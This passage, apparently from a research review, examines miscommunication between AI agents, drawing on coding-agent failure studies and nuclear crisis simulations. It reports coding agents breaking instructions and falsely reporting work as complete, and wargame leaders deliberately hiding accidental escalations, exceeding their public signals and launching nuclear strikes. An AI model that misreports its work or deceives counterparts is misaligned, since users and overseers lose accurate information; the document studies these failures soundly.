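One failure they describe is the misdirected request, in which an agent asks a partner to analyse material that only the asking agent has. This is perhaps the closest these records come to an illusion of transparency, since asking someone to analyse a file normally assumes that they can read it. One partner replied that it did not have the contract and that such files were "probably on your machine". Others answered without mentioning that they lacked the file, which would leave any mistaken belief uncorrected.

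However, one of the published examples suggests the opposite. A lead agent working on a legal comparison wrote "Background you need" to a specialist and then described a confidential memo, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the specialist had already read it. Shekkizhar and colleagues set out to show which failures occur, not how often, so it is unclear whether misdirected requests are common.

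Other agents failed to ask their partners for information they needed. Lead agents in the legal tasks listed documents as "not provided" when another agent in their directory held them. One lead explained that the other agents had "no role in this deliverable". Whether a lead contacted its partners depended mostly on whether its instructions said what those partners held. The transparency gap applies to facts an agent already has, so it doesn't capture this failure to ask for missing ones.

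Calculating that gap requires knowing whether a partner had a document and how likely the agent thought this was. The workspace logs show whether the partner had it, but nobody asked the agents for their estimates.

### Developers and their coding agents

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,574 real sessions, dating from September 2024 to April 2026, in which developers worked with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, then discarded those that the evidence did not support, which left 16,118 episodes.

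The most common problems were breaking an explicit instruction (38% of episodes), misreading what the developer wanted (27%) and misreporting the work (23%). Some episodes involved more than one of these. In one case of misreporting, an agent told a developer that ten out of ten tasks were complete, and the developer then ran into an error about a missing database column. The developer was uninformed because the agent's report was false, not because the agent thought the developer already knew.

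None of the categories covers an agent that leaves something out because it thinks the developer knows it. The method could easily have missed such omissions even if they were common, because developers can't object to them without noticing them. Tang and colleagues also point out that developers often fix a problem themselves without telling the agent.

Ambiguous or incomplete instructions from developers were a cause of 15% of the episodes. One developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent built a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled. The developer then asked, "how do i navigate to the next page!?" The developer may have had page buttons in mind and thought the request made that clear, which would be an ordinary human illusion of transparency. Or the developer may not have considered the design until it appeared on the screen.

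Repairing misunderstandings fell mostly to these developers. Only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution, and 91% of those came after the developer pushed back. Agents corrected themselves in just 3%. Tang and colleagues doubt that developers can keep supervising agents this way as the agents take on longer background jobs. Two agents working without a person would have to notice such misunderstandings themselves.

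### What engineers report

Companies that run agents in teams also publish accounts of what goes wrong and advice, such as Anthropic's documentation, described earlier, on what to tell a subagent. Du and colleagues cite further reports by Anthropic's engineers that an agent starting a new coding session has to guess about earlier work left half-finished and undocumented. They also cite a run described by the AI company Prime Intellect, in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code, suspected interference by its subagents, and gave its research advisors read-only instructions.

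Companies' accounts of failures in their own agent systems are good evidence that missing context causes trouble in practice. Engineers can see every prompt and log in their own system, so they can often establish exactly what a subagent lacked. But companies choose which incidents to describe, so readers can't tell from these accounts how often this happens. Readers also can't infer the cause from the usual advice to write fuller briefs, since a fuller brief would also help if the main agent had merely overlooked a detail.

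Du and colleagues replaced a team with new agents that had no memory of its work. The new agents scored 25.4% for correct behaviour of their software when they inherited no rules from the old team, 34.6% when they received its rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced those rules. Written rules therefore helped less on their own than with enforcement, just as some of the failing pairs in *CooperBench* had the information they needed but did not act on it.

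### From a failure record to a test

Most of the labels in these studies come from models. Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as an annotator, and Khatua and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the symptoms of failure, but not the causes. Even experts have difficulty judging causes. In the study of developers, two experts agreed on the cause in 65% of a sample of episodes, and GPT-5.4 matched their final decision in 72%. The model labeled the cause as impossible to determine from the log in 27% of all episodes. Agreement would probably be lower on whether an agent overestimated what its partner knew, because that is a finer distinction than any of these categories.

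Many of the records also cover only failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, bases its categories on discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Without the successful runs, a researcher can't tell whether a behavior causes failures or is just common. Successful runs can contain the same mistakes. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a legal agent that said some excerpts from a local law were missing, although the only other agent had them. Its report still scored 0.91 out of 1.

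A record also cannot show what would have happened if an agent had sent one more sentence. *CooperBench* is a partial exception because the researchers ran the same tasks with and without messages. Allowing messages did not significantly raise the agents' success, although someone who read only the failed runs without messages might have concluded that the agents needed a way to talk.

Saved logs could allow better tests. Jiang and colleagues restarted agents just before they replied to a user. Researchers could likewise restart a *CooperBench* run just before an agent sends a message that omits an important parameter value. One copy of the agent would estimate the probability that its partner knows the value, a second would receive a notice that the partner has not seen the agent's feature description, and a third would continue unchanged. The partner's context window would show whether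 it had the value. If the first copy gave a high probability, the partner lacked the value, and only the copy with the notice mentioned it, the most likely reason for the original omission would be that the agent wrongly believed its partner knew the value.

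## Misread signals and escalation between agents

When two coding agents misunderstand each other, the usual cost is a failed merge. Agents that act for different owners could do more damage, because each may take the other's behaviour for a threat and respond to it. In the outage example, the sequence would run as follows:

1. The buyer's agent stops ordering because of a payment failure that only it can see.
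2. It believes that the supplier's agent knows about the failure.
3. It therefore sends no explanation.
4. The supplier's agent takes the silence as hostile, for example as a way to force down the price.
5. To protect itself, the supplier's agent sells the reserved stock to another customer.
6. The buyer's agent, which thinks the supplier knew the harmless reason for the pause, takes the sale as an unprovoked attack.

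The supplier's agent might also hear nothing for some other reason, such as a broken message channel, and still sell the stock. But a buyer's agent that knew the supplier had no explanation could see why the sale happened and write to correct the misunderstanding. The false belief both prevents the explanation and later makes a defensive move look aggressive.

In international relations, the spiral model explains how states that want only security can end up at war. One state arms out of fear, its neighbour takes this as aggression and arms too, and the first state sees its fears confirmed. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare trace the model to a 1976 book by the political scientist Robert Jervis. His earlier article, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), describes how actors who do not try to conceal their intentions tend to assume that others perceive them accurately. This belief can keep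 a spiral going, because a state that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious will attribute its neighbour's defences to hostility rather than fear. The buyer's agent reasons the same way about the stock, but its own first move was a fault rather than a defensive measure, so the spiral itself starts only when the supplier sells.

Jervis gives two wartime examples. Early in the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to keep limits on bombing. Each knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly thought the other side could see them too. Before Pearl Harbor, officials in Washington warned the local army commander to expect "hostile action". They meant an attack from outside, but he thought they meant sabotage. The officials also wrongly believed he had received intercepted Japanese messages pointing to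 a possible surprise attack. This was a large transparency gap, though it was between people on the same side.

### One retaliation, two conclusions

Some invented numbers show how much can depend on the buyer's belief about what the supplier knows. Suppose the supplier's agent starts with a 20% estimate that the buyer is hostile. An unexplained silence has a probability of 0.6 if the buyer is hostile and 0.1 if it is not. By Bayes' rule:

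P(hostile buyer | silence) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

Suppose also that either agent retaliates once its estimate reaches 60%. The supplier's agent therefore sells the stock.

The buyer's agent also starts at 20%. It expects retaliation with probability 0.7 from a hostile supplier, 0.05 from a friendly one that knew about the outage, and 0.5 from a friendly one that did not. If p is the probability it gives to the supplier's having known, then:

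P(hostile supplier | retaliation) = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.8 × [0.05p + 0.5(1 − p)])

| p | Chance that a friendly supplier would retaliate | Buyer's estimate that the supplier is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.455 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 39% |
| 0.7 | 0.185 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 78% |

Suppose an automatic notice of the outage reaches the supplier 10% of the time. A buyer's agent that estimates a 10% chance that the supplier knew (p = 0.1) has a transparency gap of zero. Its suspicion of the supplier ends at 28%, and it does not retaliate. An agent that is sure the supplier knew has a gap of 0.9. Its suspicion ends at 78%, and it retaliates. Both agents saw the same sale, began with the same suspicion and applied Bayes' rule correctly.

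With these numbers, a moderate error does little harm, because p has to exceed about 0.85 before the buyer's agent reaches 60%. The result also depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that a friendly supplier that knew about the outage would still sell the stock. If the stock were perishable, that probability might be 0.3, and the buyer's agent would then reach only 37% even if it were certain that the supplier knew. The illusion is most dangerous when a friendly agent that knew the facts would almost never have acted that way.

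The curse of knowledge could have the same result. If asked, an agent might correctly estimate a 10% chance that the supplier knew, but still interpret the sale as though the supplier had read the error message. It would also arrive at 78%, so an observer can't tell from an escalation alone which error caused it.

### Accidents that only one side knew about

Crisis simulations are the closest experiments to this chain. The most detailed one, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), reproduces several of the chain's steps. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

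On every turn, each leader assessed the situation and the opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action. The action did not have to match the signal, and both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a score, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

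The game could also make a leader's action look more hostile than the leader intended. When a leader chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating the action by one to three steps. Only that leader learned that the escalation was an accident, while the rival saw just the harsher action. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. No leader ever told its rival that an escalation was unintended, even though leaders had been prompted to consider doing so.

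The rivals read the accidents as deliberate. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. That may be too harsh, because the rivals could not tell that these actions were accidents, and the models often deliberately went further than they had signalled. In the middle of the scale, 70% of Claude's actions went beyond its signals.

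The leaders did not assume that the rival already knew an action was accidental. In its private reasoning, Claude described one of its accidents as something "which they don't know was accidental", and thought it might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Gemini thought that an accident had probably convinced its rival that it was more risk-prone than it really was, and planned to take advantage. In these cases, the leaders correctly believed that the rival didn't know, and apparently kept quiet because its ignorance was useful.

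One remark may reflect an illusion of transparency. In a game against GPT-5.2, Claude worried that an accident "may have revealed my reluctance to intentionally escalate". By itself, the accident could reveal this only if GPT-5.2 knew it was an accident. But Claude may have been thinking of how mild its other moves looked by comparison, and Payne does not link the remark to any later escalation.

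The game was also a lenient test, because asking a leader to consider disclosing an accident implies that the rival does not know about it. An agent with an error message in its context window may get no such hint.

Payne's data could support a better test of the illusion of transparency. On each turn, the leaders assessed how well their opponent predicted their moves. The opponents' forecasts were within 50 points of the true action between 51% and 66% of the time, depending on the model. Comparing the leaders' assessments with the accuracy of these forecasts would show whether leaders overestimated how predictable they were to their rivals, but Payne reports only the accuracy.

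### Goals, deadlines and rules

Escalation in the simulations could have many other explanations. In Payne's game, the side that took the harsher action generally gained territory, and a bigger difference in harshness brought a bigger gain, so escalating was often the way to win. Deadlines may also have contributed. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one, but the games with deadlines also used different and more alarming scenarios. According to the briefing in one of them, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation.

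Under these conditions, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and no leader chose any of the eight options for making concessions. A leader could behave this way without being wrong about what its rival knew.

A smaller set of games suggests that escalation depends on the players' goals in particular. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, including after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

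League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne's had them choose from a menu, and they do not know whether this or the lack of set goals explains the restraint. They contrast their hypothesis with that of the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame escalation on training text full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. Both explanations would apply even if every player knew what the other had seen.

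The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight agents represented different nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 preset actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated at first in every scenario, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

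GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, escalated most, which suggests that such training affects escalation. Rivera and colleagues also collected the agents' stated reasons and were worried by those about deterrence and striking first. These reasons don't show an agent assuming that another nation knew its private information.

A game's rules can also prevent a spiral. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game between two models in which neither can see everything the other does. In all 46 matches that ended in a nuclear launch, the winner launched once and the loser never did. The loser could not have retaliated, because launches were secret and took effect at the same time as the other side's move. The more informative result is that no losing model launched pre-emptively out of fear, even when it had built a silo.

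In some wargames, a language model also decides what happens after an ambiguous move. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among the ways such games can go wrong. Matlin argues that these games can expose failures in AI agents but cannot show that an agent is safe to use. Payne's game avoids the adjudication problem because fixed formulas determined the results. When a model does the judging, researchers need to check whether the players or the judge made the crisis worse.

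None of these simulations shows that an agent escalated because it wrongly believed its rival shared its private knowledge. Most could not have shown this, because the researchers neither varied what the rival knew nor asked the agents about it. Researchers could test for it using Payne's accidents. After an accident, they could tell one copy of the leader that the rival had seen only the action, and give another copy no such notice. If the informed copy was less likely to treat the rival's next move as aggression, that would be good evidence for the last step of the chain.

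### Messages that pass through several assistants

A misunderstanding could also become dangerous inside one government. In Abbaschian's example, described earlier, a head of state's vague request passes through two AI assistants and reaches a minister as an urgent order. Abbaschian argues that none of the four exchanges offers a chance to correct misunderstandings, so a mistake made in the first remains in the fourth, where it looks authoritative. If each exchange had an independent 10% chance of introducing an error and nobody caught any, at least one error would get through 34% of the time. If people or agents caught four out of five errors, that would fall to about 8%.

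The example and its percentages are invented, and Abbaschian leaves the question of how errors build up along a chain to later work. The example illustrates how a harmless request could become an order, but it includes no adversary. The hostile reading and the retaliation would have to come from another state that saw the result.

Abbaschian covers hostile readings separately, calling them attributional distortion. In another constructed case, one person is short on time and sends a brief reply to a detailed analysis, and the recipient takes it as dismissive. Abbaschian rates the support for this mechanism as moderate and the support for the paper's other ten mechanisms of misunderstanding as high. The supporting research was also done on people, so it is weak evidence that the supplier's agent would read silence the same way.

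### When an explanation helps

The buyer's agent can easily break the chain by writing a sentence to explain the pause. How much the sentence helps depends on how often a hostile buyer would write it too. Suppose friendly buyers always explained a pause. If one in ten hostile buyers that stopped ordering invented an outage, an explanation would lower the supplier's agent's estimate that the buyer is hostile from 60% to 13%. If half of them did, the estimate would fall to 43%, and if all of them did, it would stay at 60%.

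The supplier's agent could also ask why the orders had stopped. That would interrupt the chain even if the buyer's agent were certain that the supplier already knew.

An agent that does not realise an explanation is necessary could get help from another copy of the model. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis observes that statesmen rarely try to see their own actions as an adversary would, and suggests that one would expect every government to have an office for reconstructing the other side's view. A fresh copy could do this for the buyer's agent. It would receive only the supplier's messages and order history, without the error message that the buyer's agent would have to set aside, and would say what the pause probably means.

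*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports evidence that communication reduces conflict. Pairs of agents chose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. An agent's payoff was highest for attacking a peaceful opponent, lower for mutual peace, lower still for mutual attack, and lowest for being attacked while doing nothing. Without messages, 65% of 80 games ended in war, compared with 42.5% when agents could send public messages. GPT-5 sometimes proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance.

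This is weaker support for explanations than it seems. Both agents knew the same rules and payoffs, so neither had private reasons to explain. The whole difference between the two conditions came from the first round, where wars fell from 51 to 33. But as Chupilkin describes the rules, each agent saw the other's messages only in later rounds, so explanations from the other side could not have caused that drop. The prospect of communicating, or the act of writing a peaceful message, may have made the agents more cautious.

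Agents also often say more than they need to, as in the resource game and the shape puzzles. A buyer's agent with this habit would probably mention the outage whatever it believed about the supplier, so it would not start this chain, though it might reveal something its owner wanted to keep secret. In Payne's games, by contrast, the leaders disclosed none of their accidents. The habit seems to weaken when agents benefit from staying silent, which is also when a hostile reading is most likely.

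Some disputes would continue even if both sides had full information. Jervis points out in *War and Misperception* that war can occur even when both sides see each other accurately. Other course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception, and treat spirals that come from real competition for security separately. If the buyer's agent had stopped ordering because it had found a cheaper supplier, telling the truth would only have confirmed the original supplier's fears. In the resource game, agents still sometimes bought too much after the researchers had revealed both sides' projects.

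In Payne's game between two copies of Claude, each copy considered the other's threats highly credible, and they had reached the nuclear options by the fourth turn. On the fifth, one copy wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral". It then chose to launch several nuclear strikes because it thought backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.
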